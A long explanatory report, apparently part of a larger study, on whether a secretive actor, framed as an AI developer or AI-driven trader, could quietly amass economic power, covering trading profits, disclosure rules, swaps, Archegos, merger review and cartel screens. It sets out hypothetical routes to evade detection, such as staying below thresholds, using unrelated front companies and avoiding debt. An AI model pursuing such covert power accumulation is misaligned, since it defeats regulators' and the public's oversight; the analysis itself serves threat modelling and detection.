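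Capacity limits would greatly slow anyone trying to get rich enough to shift the balance of power. At Medallion's 66% a year, $100 million would grow to $1 trillion in about 18 years if it could compound freely. If the fund instead stopped growing at $10 billion, which it would reach after about nine years, it would earn $6.6 billion a year, as its size would stay fixed like Medallion's, and need about 150 more years to make the rest. A far better trader would get there much sooner, but the ceiling would still cause most of the delay. At 1,000% a year, the same growth would take less than four years without a ceiling. With a ceiling of $10 billion, the trader would reach it in about two years and then need about ten more.

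### Trading every market at once

That last sum assumes a fixed $10 billion ceiling, but an AI that could forecast better or follow more markets would raise it. Suppose for simplicity that the world's stock markets trade $1 trillion a day, that every share typically moves 2%, and that the AI makes a new forecast for each share on each of 250 trading days.

| Rise or fall correctly expected | Share of daily volume | Daily orders | Profit per year |
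|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | $10 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 0.4% | 4% | $40 billion | $13 billion |
| 0.8% | 16% | $160 billion | $107 billion |

These profits are too high because they again leave out the cost of closing each position, and because the prices of many shares move together. Medallion's $6.6 billion falls between the first two rows, so those two estimates are at least in a realistic range. If the same law holds for currencies, an AI that could predict moves of 0.1% in a market with 0.5% volatility might make another $11 billion a year from the roughly $3.2 trillion traded daily for immediate delivery.

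Jane Street's 2025 revenue was six times Medallion's capped annual profit, which shows that a firm active in many markets can earn much more than Medallion. But in the scenario in the table's third row, the AI would still need more than nine years to make $1 trillion, and it would account for about a sixth of the world's share trading. Brokers, exchanges and competitors would know that such a firm existed. That might not alarm them, because Citadel Securities handles more than a fifth of American share trading and people regard it as an ordinary, if very successful, business.

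A trader can profitably invest far more money using foresight about large, slow changes than using forecasts of tomorrow's price. Suppose the AI expects shares in the same company, which trade $500 million a day, to rise by 30% within a year. It could buy ten days' worth of volume, or $5 billion, over several months. If the square-root law still holds at that size, its buying would eventually push the price up by about 6% and add about 4% to its average cost, leaving a profit of roughly $1.3 billion from one company. Trading the same shares on daily forecasts of 0.2% would have made less than $1 million in the year.

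An AI developer might well have this foresight, since it would know before anyone else which industries its next model could disrupt. Situational Awareness made its fortune on such bets without any secret technology. But a secretive actor could have trouble hiding large bets, because a $5 billion stake might be 5% of a company, and ownership-disclosure rules cover holdings of that size.

### Whether the losers would notice first

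Dealers track how prices move after they trade with each customer. If a bank sells euros to a hedge fund and the euro usually rises within a minute of the sale, the bank is losing money to that fund, and its software will soon quote the fund worse prices or none at all. This tracking is probably the fastest detection system in finance. It detects lawful trading as well as abuse, because the bank cares only about its losses.

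It works best when the dealer knows the customer and the losses come quickly. On an exchange, the dealer usually can't see who was on the other side. If the AI forecasts prices weeks ahead, each counterparty's loss is also hard to separate from normal market movements. A profit of $100 billion a year would be less than 0.1% of the value of the world's shares, so pension savers would not notice it. Professional traders would notice if much of the money came from them, because $100 billion is nearly twice what Jane Street and Citadel Securities together took in during 2025.

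People who notice unusual trading might still not discover who was responsible. In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative share funds suddenly lost money on the same days, although the overall market was fairly calm. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, then both at MIT, concluded from the pattern that at least one large fund had probably sold a similar portfolio in a hurry. Professionals noticed within hours that something was wrong, but the identity of the first seller has never been publicly confirmed.

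Competitors who do suspect something may prefer to stay quiet. They have no general duty to report another firm's success, and a complaint could invite questions about their own trading, as Jane Street found. They are more likely to hire the successful firm's staff, copy its trades or reduce their own exposure.

Renaissance had money in a fund linked to Madoff, and in 2003 its staff exchanged emails about why his returns made no sense, raising some of the same doubts as Markopolos. The firm cut its investment by about half but did not alert the SEC. SEC examiners found the emails by chance in 2004 during a routine examination of Renaissance. The emails led to one of the examinations of Madoff that failed to uncover his fraud.

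## Hidden stakes and the rules that require disclosure

A lawful $5 billion bet on one company can be hard to keep secret, because many countries require investors to disclose large holdings so that the company and its other shareholders know who might be about to take control. But the main American rules are based on how many votes an investor holds, not how much money the investor stands to make. In 2020 and 2021, the family office Archegos built up about $160 billion in bets that did not appear in any public filing.

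### Who has to report, and when

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares in an American listed company must file a Schedule 13D with the SEC, which publishes it. Owners must identify themselves and disclose where the money came from and what they plan to do with the company. Anyone who can vote or sell the shares counts as a beneficial owner, so dividing a stake among subsidiaries doesn't reduce it. Investors who agree to act together count as one owner. In guidance last updated in November 2026, SEC staff discuss a customer who ordered up to 4.9% of a company's shares but whose broker bought more than 5% by mistake. The customer has to file despite refusing to pay for the excess.

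The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) cut the time buyers have to report a large stake from ten days to five business days, though they can keep buying in the meantime. Investors who don't want to influence control of the company can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, and fund managers and other institutions get much longer to file it. An institution that acquires 7% of a company in early January may not have to report it until the middle of May.

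Form 13F requires a firm that manages at least $100 million of American listed shares in total to list them every quarter. This includes a company investing its own money, but not an individual doing so. In 2020 the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $3.5 billion, which would have excused about nine in ten filers, but it dropped the proposal after widespread opposition. The agency's latest plans contain no change to Form 13F, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). They do include lighter requirements for reporting short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. A court sent the short-position rule back to the SEC for more economic analysis, and investors won't have to comply before January 2028.

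| Report | What counts | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 13D (US) | More than 5% of a company's voting shares | Five business days after the trade | Everyone |
| Schedule 13G (US) | The same, held without any aim of control | Five business days, or 45 days after the quarter ends for most institutions | Everyone |
| Form 13F (US) | All American listed shares and some options, for firms with at least $100 million of them | 45 days after the quarter ends | Everyone |
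| Major holdings (EU) | Votes from 5%, or less in some countries, including derivatives settled in cash | Four trading days, then up to three more for the company to publish | Everyone |
| Major holdings (UK) | Votes from 3% in British companies, including derivatives settled in cash | Two trading days, then one more for the company to publish | Everyone |
| Large futures positions (US) | Positions above a level set for each contract | Daily | The CFTC; the public sees weekly totals |
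| Share swaps (US) | Every contract | Within 24 hours | The SEC; the public sees prices and sizes without names |

The last two rows cover positions that regulators can see but the public can't. The CFTC knows who controls a large futures account because it can require the trader to fill in a form naming the owners and controllers. On Fridays it publishes only totals for whole classes of trader, such as hedge funds, so the public can't pick out one fund's position.

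### A gain without a vote

The holder of a total return swap receives the gains and bears the losses on a share without owning it. Suppose a fund agrees a swap with a bank on one million shares that cost $50 each, and deposits $10 million as security, known as margin. If the price rises to $60, the bank owes the fund $10 million, and if it falls to $40, the fund owes the bank the same amount. The fund also pays the bank interest, because it gets the profit on $50 million of shares for a deposit of $10 million.

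The bank doesn't want to gamble on the share price, so it normally buys a million shares itself. The purchase moves the share price just as an order from the fund would, but the bank is the shareholder, and its name appears on Form 13F. In a standard contract the fund has no say in how the bank votes and no right to buy the shares when the swap ends.

In 2008, a New York court considered whether such a fund is a beneficial owner. Two hedge funds, TCI and 3G, were trying to get their candidates onto the board of the railway company CSX. TCI had swaps with eight banks that gave it the gains on more than 14% of CSX's shares, worth over $2.5 billion, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Staff Advises That 13D Disclosure Requirements Do Not Extend to Total* (2008). CSX argued that TCI should have disclosed this. The SEC's staff sided with TCI. The judge, Lewis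 Kaplan, accepted that the swaps gave TCI no legal power over the banks' shares, according to Mondaq's *Court Holds Total Return Swaps Confer 13D Beneficial Ownership*, but treated TCI as an owner because it had used the swaps to avoid disclosure. In 2011, the appeals court judges couldn't agree on the question and left it open.

In July 2026 the SEC's staff restated more firmly that a standard cash-settled swap does not make its holder a beneficial owner, and that entering into one is not in itself evidence of a scheme to evade the rules. It could be evidence if, for example, the holder used the swap to tell the bank how to vote, or arranged in advance to get the bank's shares. In *SEC Issues New Interpretation Q&As Relating to Formation of Investment Vehicles* (2026), a note that reprints the guidance, the law firm Olshan expects it to reassure investors who build an economic interest through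 swaps. The guidance is consistent with a law about control, but it also means that a regulator who finds a very large swap has found nothing improper unless there is a side arrangement, which may not appear in the trading data.

European regulators, by contrast, require investors to add cash-settled derivatives to their shares when working out whether they have reached a disclosure threshold. This requirement has applied in Britain since 2009 and across the European Union since 2015. Under those rules, TCI would have had to reveal its 14%.

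### How Archegos grew

Bill Hwang ran a hedge fund called Tiger Asia, which pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012 over insider trading. He returned his clients' money and turned the firm into Archegos, which invested his own fortune. According to the SEC, Archegos grew from about $1.6 billion of capital and $10 billion of bets in March 2020 to more than $36 billion of capital and about $160 billion of bets a year later.

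Archegos put much of this into about a dozen shares, through swaps with many of the world's largest investment banks. Its largest bet was on the media company ViacomCBS, whose share price rose from about $12 to $100 in that year. Archegos helped cause the rise. When it added to its swaps, the banks bought shares, which pushed the price up. This produced a profit on its existing swaps, which served as margin for more. By March 2021 its swaps covered around half of the ViacomCBS shares available for trading. A Schedule 13D showing a position about ten times the 5% threshold would have been hard to overlook, but Archegos didn't have to file one for its swaps.

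Each bank knew what its own swaps with Archegos were worth, but not how many other banks had sold it the same bet. When they asked, Archegos lied. *Archegos founder Bill Hwang seeks pardon for fraud that cost banks US$10b* reports that, according to prosecutors, Hwang had his staff tell banks that the firm had large, easy-to-sell positions in companies like Apple and Microsoft. It actually held a few stocks that were much harder to sell.

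The banks also had their own warnings. An outside review for Credit Suisse, published in July 2021, found that its risk staff had seen Archegos exceed the bank's internal limits many times over. The bank was asking for margin of only about 7.5% on Archegos's swaps. It proposed raising the margin in February 2021, but while Archegos put off discussing the increase, Credit Suisse paid out $2.4 billion of the firm's gains in just over a week in March. The bank had earned about $17.5 million from Archegos in 2020.

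### Five days in March

ViacomCBS unknowingly exposed the secret. Its managers saw a share price of $100 and decided to raise money. On Monday, March 22, 2021, the company announced that it would sell $3 billion of new shares. Investors thought the price too high, and by Wednesday evening it had fallen by 30%.

The banks made margin calls, demands for more cash to cover the losses on a position, and Archegos couldn't pay them all. On Thursday evening Archegos held a call with its banks to ask for time, and told them it had $9 billion to $10 billion left against $120 billion of bets. This was the first time the banks had heard the total. Some hoped to agree on an orderly sale, while others, including Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, sold their shares quickly. Credit Suisse was slower and lost $5.5 billion. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, and Morgan Stanley and UBS lost roughly $900 million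 each.

Prosecutors charged Hwang and his finance chief, Patrick Halligan, in April 2022. The defence argued that the trades were lawful and that Hwang had simply believed in the companies. His lawyers sought documents from 11 banks to show that he had not used his "lawfully executed swaps" to move prices, according to Inner City Press. They also got a former Archegos trader to concede that Oprah Winfrey's interview with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle had lifted ViacomCBS' shares, according to Law360's *USA v. HWANG*. In July 2024 a jury convicted both men of fraud and market manipulation. Shareholders lost $100 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Billionaire hedge funder sipped a drink as he was found criminally responsible* (2024).

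Hwang received an 18-year sentence and Halligan eight years. The firm's director of risk, who had testified against them, avoided prison. As of January 2026, Hwang was free on bail while he appealed and had asked the Justice Department for a pardon.

The convictions rest on the lies to the banks and the effort to push up prices, since size and secrecy alone would not have been crimes. Investors who had lost money in the same shares sued Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley for selling before the news was public. At a hearing in May 2025, appeal judges found it uncomfortable that Archegos could quietly amass such positions, but noted that the SEC allows the swaps (Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025)). They later ruled for the banks (Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Limits Insider Trading Liability for Prime Brokers*).

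European officials already had data on Archegos' bets, because banks there had to report their derivatives to central databases. In 2022 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, used those reports to show that the bets had grown larger and more concentrated in the weeks before Archegos collapsed, but nobody had run that analysis at the time. The SEC's own swap reporting began in November 2021, eight months after the collapse. If a firm trades under one identity, an SEC analyst who thinks to look could now add up its swaps across all its American banks, which none of those banks could do in 2021.

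### Porsche and Volkswagen

Porsche's attempt to take over Volkswagen shows how a company can disclose part of its position in another company and hide the rest. Porsche, then a small and very profitable carmaker, had been openly buying Volkswagen shares since 2005, and by September 2008 it had disclosed a stake of about 35%. In March 2008 it had denied planning to raise its stake to 75%, the level at which it could hope to take control of Volkswagen's cash.

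Investors also knew that Porsche had options on Volkswagen, because its accounts showed the profits from them. For the financial year ending in July 2008, Porsche reported a pre-tax profit of €8.6 billion on sales of €7.5 billion, and about €6.8 billion of the profit came from those options. But investors didn't know how many shares the options covered, because the options paid out in cash, and German law at the time required disclosure only of options that gave the holder a right to the shares themselves.

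On Sunday, October 26, 2008, Porsche announced that it held 42.6% of Volkswagen's voting shares and cash options on another 31.5%. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20%, and the banks that had sold the options had presumably bought shares to hedge them. That left about 6% for everyone else. Many hedge funds had borrowed Volkswagen shares and sold them, betting that the price would fall, and they now had to buy back roughly twice as many shares as were left. The price rose from about €210 on Friday to more than €1,000 on Tuesday, which briefly made Volkswagen the most valuable company in the world.

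So the secret came out because Porsche chose to reveal it. The company said it wanted to give short sellers a chance to close their positions calmly. It was also running out of time, because it had borrowed heavily and the financial crisis was making loans hard to renew. Within a year it had to accept a rescue in which Volkswagen bought its car business, although the families behind Porsche gained control of a majority of Volkswagen's votes. Germany extended its disclosure law to cover cash options in 2012. In 2016 a German court acquitted Porsche's former chief executive and finance chief of market manipulation.

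Porsche's published profits are the most important clue for detecting a hidden power grab. They were enormous, audited, and plainly unrelated to selling cars. Analysts joked that Porsche was a hedge fund with a carmaker attached, but they failed to work out how close it was to controlling Volkswagen.

### Salomon Brothers' borrowed names

Salomon Brothers, one of the largest dealers in American government debt, hid its position more simply, by using other people's names. The Treasury sells this debt at auction. In 1990, after Paul Mozer, the head of Salomon's government bond desk, bid for more than the whole amount on offer, the Treasury barred anyone from bidding for more than 35% of an issue.

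At an auction of five-year notes in February 1991, Mozer bid for 35% in Salomon's name and submitted two more bids of the same size in the names of customers who hadn't authorised them. Salomon got 57% of the notes. One of those customers, Mercury Asset Management, belonged to the same group as the bank S.G. Warburg, which had made a small bid of its own. Treasury officials noticed that Mercury's and Warburg's combined bids exceeded the limit, and in April they wrote to Mercury about it.

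Mozer received a copy. He told Mercury that its name was on the bid because of a clerical error, and confessed to his superiors at Salomon. They agreed that they should tell the authorities, but didn't for more than three months. In May, Salomon and a few clients gained control of nearly all of a new issue of two-year notes. Other dealers had sold notes they didn't yet own, and had to pay Salomon's price to get them. The dealers complained, regulators began to investigate, and in August the firm admitted the false bids. Its chief executive resigned, it paid $290 million, and Mozer served four months in prison.

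A routine check had found the false bid within two months. But the officials were looking for related companies that had bid too much, when in fact a customer, Mercury, hadn't bid at all. A telephone call asking Mercury to confirm its order might have ended the scheme. The Treasury has since required customers who win very large amounts to confirm their bids in writing.

### The rule the SEC withdrew

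In December 2021, nine months after Archegos collapsed, the SEC proposed Rule 10B-1 to make large swap positions public. It would have applied to anyone whose swaps on a company's shares exceeded $300 million or 5% of the class. According to a summary by AIMA, a hedge fund trade body, the holder would have had to file a report by the next business day with its name, legal entity identifier and positions in the underlying shares and related instruments. Archegos's swaps on ViacomCBS would have passed $300 million very early.

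A companion proposal in 2022 would have treated holders of cash-settled derivatives other than swaps as owners of the underlying shares if they wanted to influence control of the company. The SEC left swaps out because it expected Rule 10B-1 to deal with them. In October 2023, it dropped the proposal and published guidance instead.

Hedge funds and their lawyers objected strongly to 10B-1, arguing that rivals would copy positions that took months of research to find, or trade against funds they knew would have to sell. Activist investors pay for their campaigns by buying cheaply before anyone knows their plans, and might do less to challenge bad managers if they had to disclose their positions overnight. The critics also pointed out that the SEC now receives the same information privately through the swap repositories.

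This last objection is strong if only regulators need to know. But in the Archegos case the banks could have acted soonest, since each would probably have demanded much more margin if it had known about the others. A private report to the SEC would not have reached them. The point about research is also fair, but it is weaker for a holder with half of a company's tradable shares than for one with $300 million in a very large company. The SEC could have addressed it by setting a higher threshold.

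The SEC never adopted the rule on swap positions. On June 12, 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 14 proposals (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues (2025), in *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule*). Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* lists the swap proposal among them. A related ban on fraud and manipulation in swaps, adopted in 2023, remains in force.

### An investor who doesn't borrow

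Debt exposed these positions more than any regulator did. Archegos failed because it couldn't meet its margin calls, and Porsche's loans forced it to negotiate. Someone who bought ViacomCBS shares at $100 without borrowing would have lost half the money by the end of that week, but no bank could have made them sell or asked what else they owned. A patient actor with its own cash would therefore not be exposed the way Archegos was.

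That safety means slower growth. In March 2020 Archegos had $1.6 billion and held bets worth more than six times as much. Without borrowing, it could have bought only $1.6 billion of shares, which would have moved prices far less and left it a rich but unremarkable investor. A trader with a superhuman advantage could accept slower growth more easily than Hwang could, because its gains wouldn't depend on its own buying pushing up prices.

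The disclosure duties would still apply, and they are stricter for investors who want control than for those who only want profit. Swaps can make money for their holder but don't let it vote for directors, so an actor that wanted to control companies would eventually need votes. It would then have to disclose its stake at 5% in the United States, 3% in Britain and 5% or less in the EU. From 10%, American rules generally also require it to report every trade within two business days, and a large enough purchase can require a merger notification beforehand.

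An honest actor that kept its stakes below 5% would still be visible but might not attract attention. Suppose a company spent $100 billion on 4% stakes in 50 firms worth $50 billion each. It would never have to file a Schedule 13D, but all 50 stakes would appear on its Form 13F every quarter. Readers would see a large new investor with a varied portfolio and far less influence than BlackRock or Vanguard, which hold more than 5% of most big American companies.

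A dishonest actor might split the shares among companies that seemed unrelated, like the woman with ten companies in the earlier example. The law would treat their holdings as one stake, and failing to report it would be an offence, but somebody would have to discover the connection. In September 2024 the SEC used data analysis to find investors and insiders who had reported their holdings or trades late, and fined 23 of them and their companies a total of more than $3.8 million. Such software compares the date of a trade with the date of the filing, so it can't detect an owner who never files. To find that owner, investigators would have to rely on account records, informants and luck.

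Companies have their own reason to look for hidden stakes, because their managers' jobs may depend on who holds the votes. British law lets a listed company write to anyone it believes has an interest in its shares and demand to know who else has an interest in them. If the person doesn't answer, the company can ask a court to suspend the votes attached to those shares.

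## Buying control of industries: merger review and cartel detection

An owner of several firms in the same industry can raise prices or cut off rivals that depend on those firms. Competition authorities try to prevent this by reviewing large purchases in advance, and they also look for separate firms that secretly fix prices. Either could uncover part of a power grab. But AI companies have gained most of their economic power by selling better products, which doesn't require buying rivals or conspiring with them.

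### What a buyer has to report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing them. According to Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026), a purchase worth more than $133.9 million now generally needs a filing if the companies are big enough, and one worth more than $535.5 million generally needs a filing regardless of their size.

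The companies then have to wait, usually for 30 days, while one of the agencies decides whether to investigate. The agency can issue a "second request" for documents, which usually holds up the deal until 30 days after the companies comply, and it can ask a court to block the deal. About 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation, according to a court ruling described in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

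Preliminary FTC figures show 2,555 reported deals in fiscal 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). On December 2, the FTC and a group of states sued to block one of the larger recent deals, Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst, a rival uniform supplier.

The HSR Act also covers share purchases. The company in the earlier example that spent $100 billion on 4% stakes in 50 firms would have paid $2 billion for each stake, far above the filing threshold. It could avoid the 50 filings under an exemption for stakes of up to 10% held "solely for the purpose of investment", but only if it stayed out of the firms' decisions.

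A buyer's merger filing must identify who ultimately controls it, and the agencies mostly have to trust that answer and the accompanying documents. In January 2025, the Justice Department sued the private equity firm KKR over 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. It alleged that KKR had altered documents in eight filings, left required documents out of ten, and made no filing for two deals, one of them worth $6.9 billion. In many cases, KKR identified the missing documents only after the department began investigating.

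KKR agreed in August 2026 to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier penalty under the HSR Act, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). VCCircle's *KKR settles US antitrust case accusing it of merger filing violations* (2026) reports that KKR said it had acted in good faith and that outside law firms would reimburse the whole sum. The settlement was still before the court in early December. KKR is well known and had made more than 100 filings since 2021, so the agencies had plenty of chances to notice a problem, but they would have fewer with a buyer that had never filed.

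### The form that a court struck down

In 2024 the FTC adopted a longer filing form that would have helped with some of the problems in this scenario. Companies had to say who could influence the merged firm's decisions, including some minority investors. They also had to list certain acquisitions from the previous five years and describe unreleased products. The FTC expected the changes to add an average of 68 hours to the 37 that a filing already took.

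The new form took effect in February 2025, and a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. The judge found that the FTC had not shown that the benefits justified the cost, partly because it couldn't name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped. This is a hard test to pass, since an agency has no list of the harmful mergers it failed to recognise. But the FTC could have looked for completed mergers that later proved harmful, and the judge reasonably objected that most filers would bear the cost of a form that helps the FTC with only a few filings.

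In March 2026, an appeals court refused to reinstate the form while it considered the case. In May it paused the appeal until the end of the year because the agencies were considering new rules and hoped to publish a proposal by then, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update* (2026). Companies can use the old, shorter form in the meantime.

The agencies have also asked for comments on "reverse acquihires", in which one company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology without formally buying the company. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Such deals often fall outside the filing rules, although they can remove a competitor as a merger would.

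### Many small purchases

HSR filings cover only 15% to 20% of American deals. The economist Thomas Wollmann has studied the rest, using a change in the law as an experiment. In 2001 Congress raised the main filing threshold from about $10 million to $50 million, and notifications abruptly fell by 70%.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared deals that the change had newly exempted from filing with larger deals that had always required it. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero. Among these deals, mergers between competitors rose sharply relative to mergers between companies in different industries, but this did not happen among the larger deals. A general merger boom would have affected both groups, so the most likely explanation is that companies started buying competitors because they expected nobody to review the deals.

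Companies also disclosed less about their purchases. In a later paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that about 60% of American deals between 1994 and 2011 had no published price. After 2001 the number of such deals rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with a published price. Lawyers had been warning clients that announcing a deal might alert authorities who would otherwise miss it. Wollmann estimates that exempt mergers between competitors affected about $658 billion of output in the decade after the change, more than half of it in deals with no published price. Most of those mergers might have happened anyway. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that the new threshold caused the consolidation of a little over $50 billion of output in ten years.

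Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the 2019 study had not shown harm to competition. Two small rivals may merge to save money, and their customers may benefit. Wollmann has since examined dialysis, where harm is easier to measure. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to a nearby clinic, so a town's whole market may be two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each.

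Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. A merger raises this index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If two of three equal clinics merge, the increase is 2 × 33.3 × 33.3, or about 2,200 points. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of which had to be reported. When a reported purchase would have produced a highly concentrated market, the FTC forced the buyer to give up the clinic in up to 90% of cases. It almost never did so when the purchase was exempt from reporting, even if the purchase created a monopoly.

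Exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration harmed patients. Survival rates fell by two percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients who went to hospital rose by four points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring a report for every dialysis deal would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. Dialysis is unusual because Medicare sets most of the prices and clinics compete on quality, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other industries. The near-total lack of enforcement probably extends to them, because the FTC can't block deals it doesn't know about.

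This weakness would help someone who wanted to dominate many local markets, and AI workers could find the targets and handle the paperwork for hundreds of purchases at once. It would be much less help in dominating a national economy. Spending $1 trillion at $100 million a time would take 10,000 purchases, about four times the number of deals that all companies report in a year. Each seller would know at least the name of the company that paid.

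Secret ownership would also distort the index. If two firms with 30% of a market each have the same hidden owner, the true level of concentration is 1,800 points higher than the authorities think. The authorities would misjudge every later merger in that market.

### US Anesthesia Partners

A company can also build market power through a long series of purchases in its own name. In 2023 the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners and Welsh Carson, the private equity firm behind it. The agency alleged that they had spent a decade buying nearly every large anesthesia practice in Texas and had then raised prices, costing Texans tens of millions of dollars a year. Brach Eichler's *FTC Reaches Deal to Restore Competition in Texas Anesthesia Market* (2026) puts the number of practices at more than a dozen.

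Welsh Carson settled in January 2025. It agreed to limit its involvement in U.S. Anesthesia Partners and to tell the FTC about certain future purchases, according to *FTC settles antitrust case against US Anesthesia Partners' parent company* (Becker's ASC). U.S. Anesthesia Partners reached a preliminary settlement in April 2026. The FTC (2026) said the deal would restore competition but kept the terms confidential so that the company could negotiate the changes. The court then paused the case until November 18. A separate private lawsuit is due for trial in January 2028, more than 15 years after the company's first purchases.

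Hospitals, insurers and doctors could all see who owned the practices, but a regulator still took about a decade to sue. There may be more cases like this one. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a newer study of the 2001 change, links that change to a shift towards deals within the same industry and towards companies that buy repeatedly. The study can't show that any particular series of purchases was harmful.

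### Banks, utilities and foreign buyers

Some industries have stricter rules, because a bad owner could do unusual damage. A buyer who wants 10% of the votes in an American bank generally has to notify a bank regulator first, and the regulator checks the buyer's identity, finances and past conduct. Many purchases of electric utilities need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and often from state officials too. If the buyer is foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, may also examine the deal for risks to national security, and the president can block it on the committee's advice.

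An American AI company buying American firms would not normally need that committee's approval. Britain's National Security and Investment Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Anyone who wants to acquire more than a quarter of a company in certain sensitive areas, including AI, must first get the government's approval.

Even the strict rules for banks have failed against buyers who lied. In 1981 the Federal Reserve allowed a group of Middle Eastern investors to buy a Washington banking group, later called First American. The investors assured officials that the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) would not control it, but several of them were holding shares on BCCI's behalf. The Federal Reserve suspected a connection from the start and questioned the investors' representatives at a hearing, but it took almost ten years to establish the truth. The evidence was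 in BCCI's own loan records. Staff were again the weak point of a secret arrangement, since an honest manager or an auditor could have disclosed those records at any time.

### Looking for cartels

Competitors can gain market power without merging if they agree on prices or divide up customers. Such an agreement is called a cartel, and in the United States it is a crime. Authorities often learn of cartels from their members. Under leniency programmes, the first company to confess usually escapes punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

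Authorities can also screen prices for signs of collusion. One sign is a price that stays unusually steady, because cartel members don't want to renegotiate whenever their costs change. The economist Rosa Abrantes-Metz and three colleagues studied suppliers who had rigged bids to sell frozen perch to the US military. After the cartel collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices rose by more than 200%.

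Bids for public contracts can show a similar pattern. Suppose four builders bid $0.88 million, $0.93 million, $1.01 million and $1.10 million for a road. The standard deviation of the bids is about 10% of their average. If the builders have agreed on a winner, they might bid $1.00 million, $1.04 million, $1.05 million and $1.06 million. The standard deviation is then only about 2.5% of the average, and the losing bids are close together but well above the winning one. Switzerland's competition commission found suspicious bids of this sort for road building in the canton of St. Gallen, opened an investigation in 2013 and fined several builders in 2016.

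A screen can't prove that companies agreed to fix prices or rig bids, so officials still need emails, recordings or a confession. Prices may be steady because costs are steady, and honest builders may bid similar amounts because they buy the same asphalt.

Firms with the same secret owner might trigger a cartel screen too, since one person would be setting all their prices. This could be one of the better chances of finding such an owner by accident, because investigators looking for contact between competitors would discover that the firms had the same owner. A leniency programme would be much less useful than it is against a cartel, because it relies on members with an interest in betraying one another, and a single owner has only employees and front men. If the owner kept prices low to drive out rivals, the firms would not look like a cartel.

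### How many cartels are caught

In 1991 the economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated that an American price-fixing cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of being caught in a given year. A later European study put the figure at about 13%. These are annual rates, so they don't mean that authorities catch only one cartel in seven. At 15% a year, a cartel has a 56% chance of being caught within five years and an 80% chance within ten.

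Even that is too optimistic for cartels in general, because both studies measured how quickly authorities found cartels using only those that were eventually caught.

Peter Ormosi, an economist at the University of East Anglia, used a method from ecology to estimate what share of the firms in cartels get caught. A biologist who wants to know how many fish are in a lake might tag 100, release them, and later catch another 100. If ten of these have tags, the lake probably contains about 1,000 fish. Ormosi treated firms that the European Commission had caught more than once as the tagged fish, and concluded that the authorities were discovering less than a fifth of the firms in cartels. The method works best if firms that have been caught are as likely to be caught again as any others. But they may have become more careful, or officials may be watching them more closely, and these would bias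 the estimate in opposite directions.

### Software that sets prices

As described earlier, programs that learn to trade can stop competing without any agreement between their owners. Pricing software used by shops and landlords may do the same. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that seemed to have started using pricing software around 2017. In areas with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all the stations had adopted it. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how often prices moved, and they could not see how the programs made decisions.

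The best-known legal case is about data that competitors share. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the Justice Department and eight states accused it of using private information from competing landlords to help them all charge more. RealPage replied that landlords were free to ignore its recommendations and that its software also helped fill empty apartments.

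Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when recommending a rent. It could still train its models on such data if the data were at least a year old. The company would also accept a court-appointed monitor, but would pay no penalty and admit no wrongdoing.

Companies can still lawfully use the same pricing software in many cases. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had each bought the same program, because the customers suing them had not shown that it shared the hotels' confidential data. Some states have gone further than federal law. New York's ban on software that coordinates rents between landlords took effect in December 2025. Since January 2026, California has barred companies in any industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from pressuring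 others to follow the algorithm's recommendations.

These laws matter for a hidden power grab because an AI company could set prices for most firms in an industry without owning any of them. It wouldn't file a merger notification or appear on any list of shareholders. The firms would know who supplied their software, but they might not know that the supplier was putting its own interests ahead of theirs.

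### Growing powerful in the open

An AI company may not need secrecy to gain economic power. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion by April 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. On November 19, 2026, it went public in the largest initial share offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Investors bought about $81 billion of shares, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the day. A fund earning $6.6 billion a year, like Medallion at its capped size, would need about 12 years to make $81 billion.

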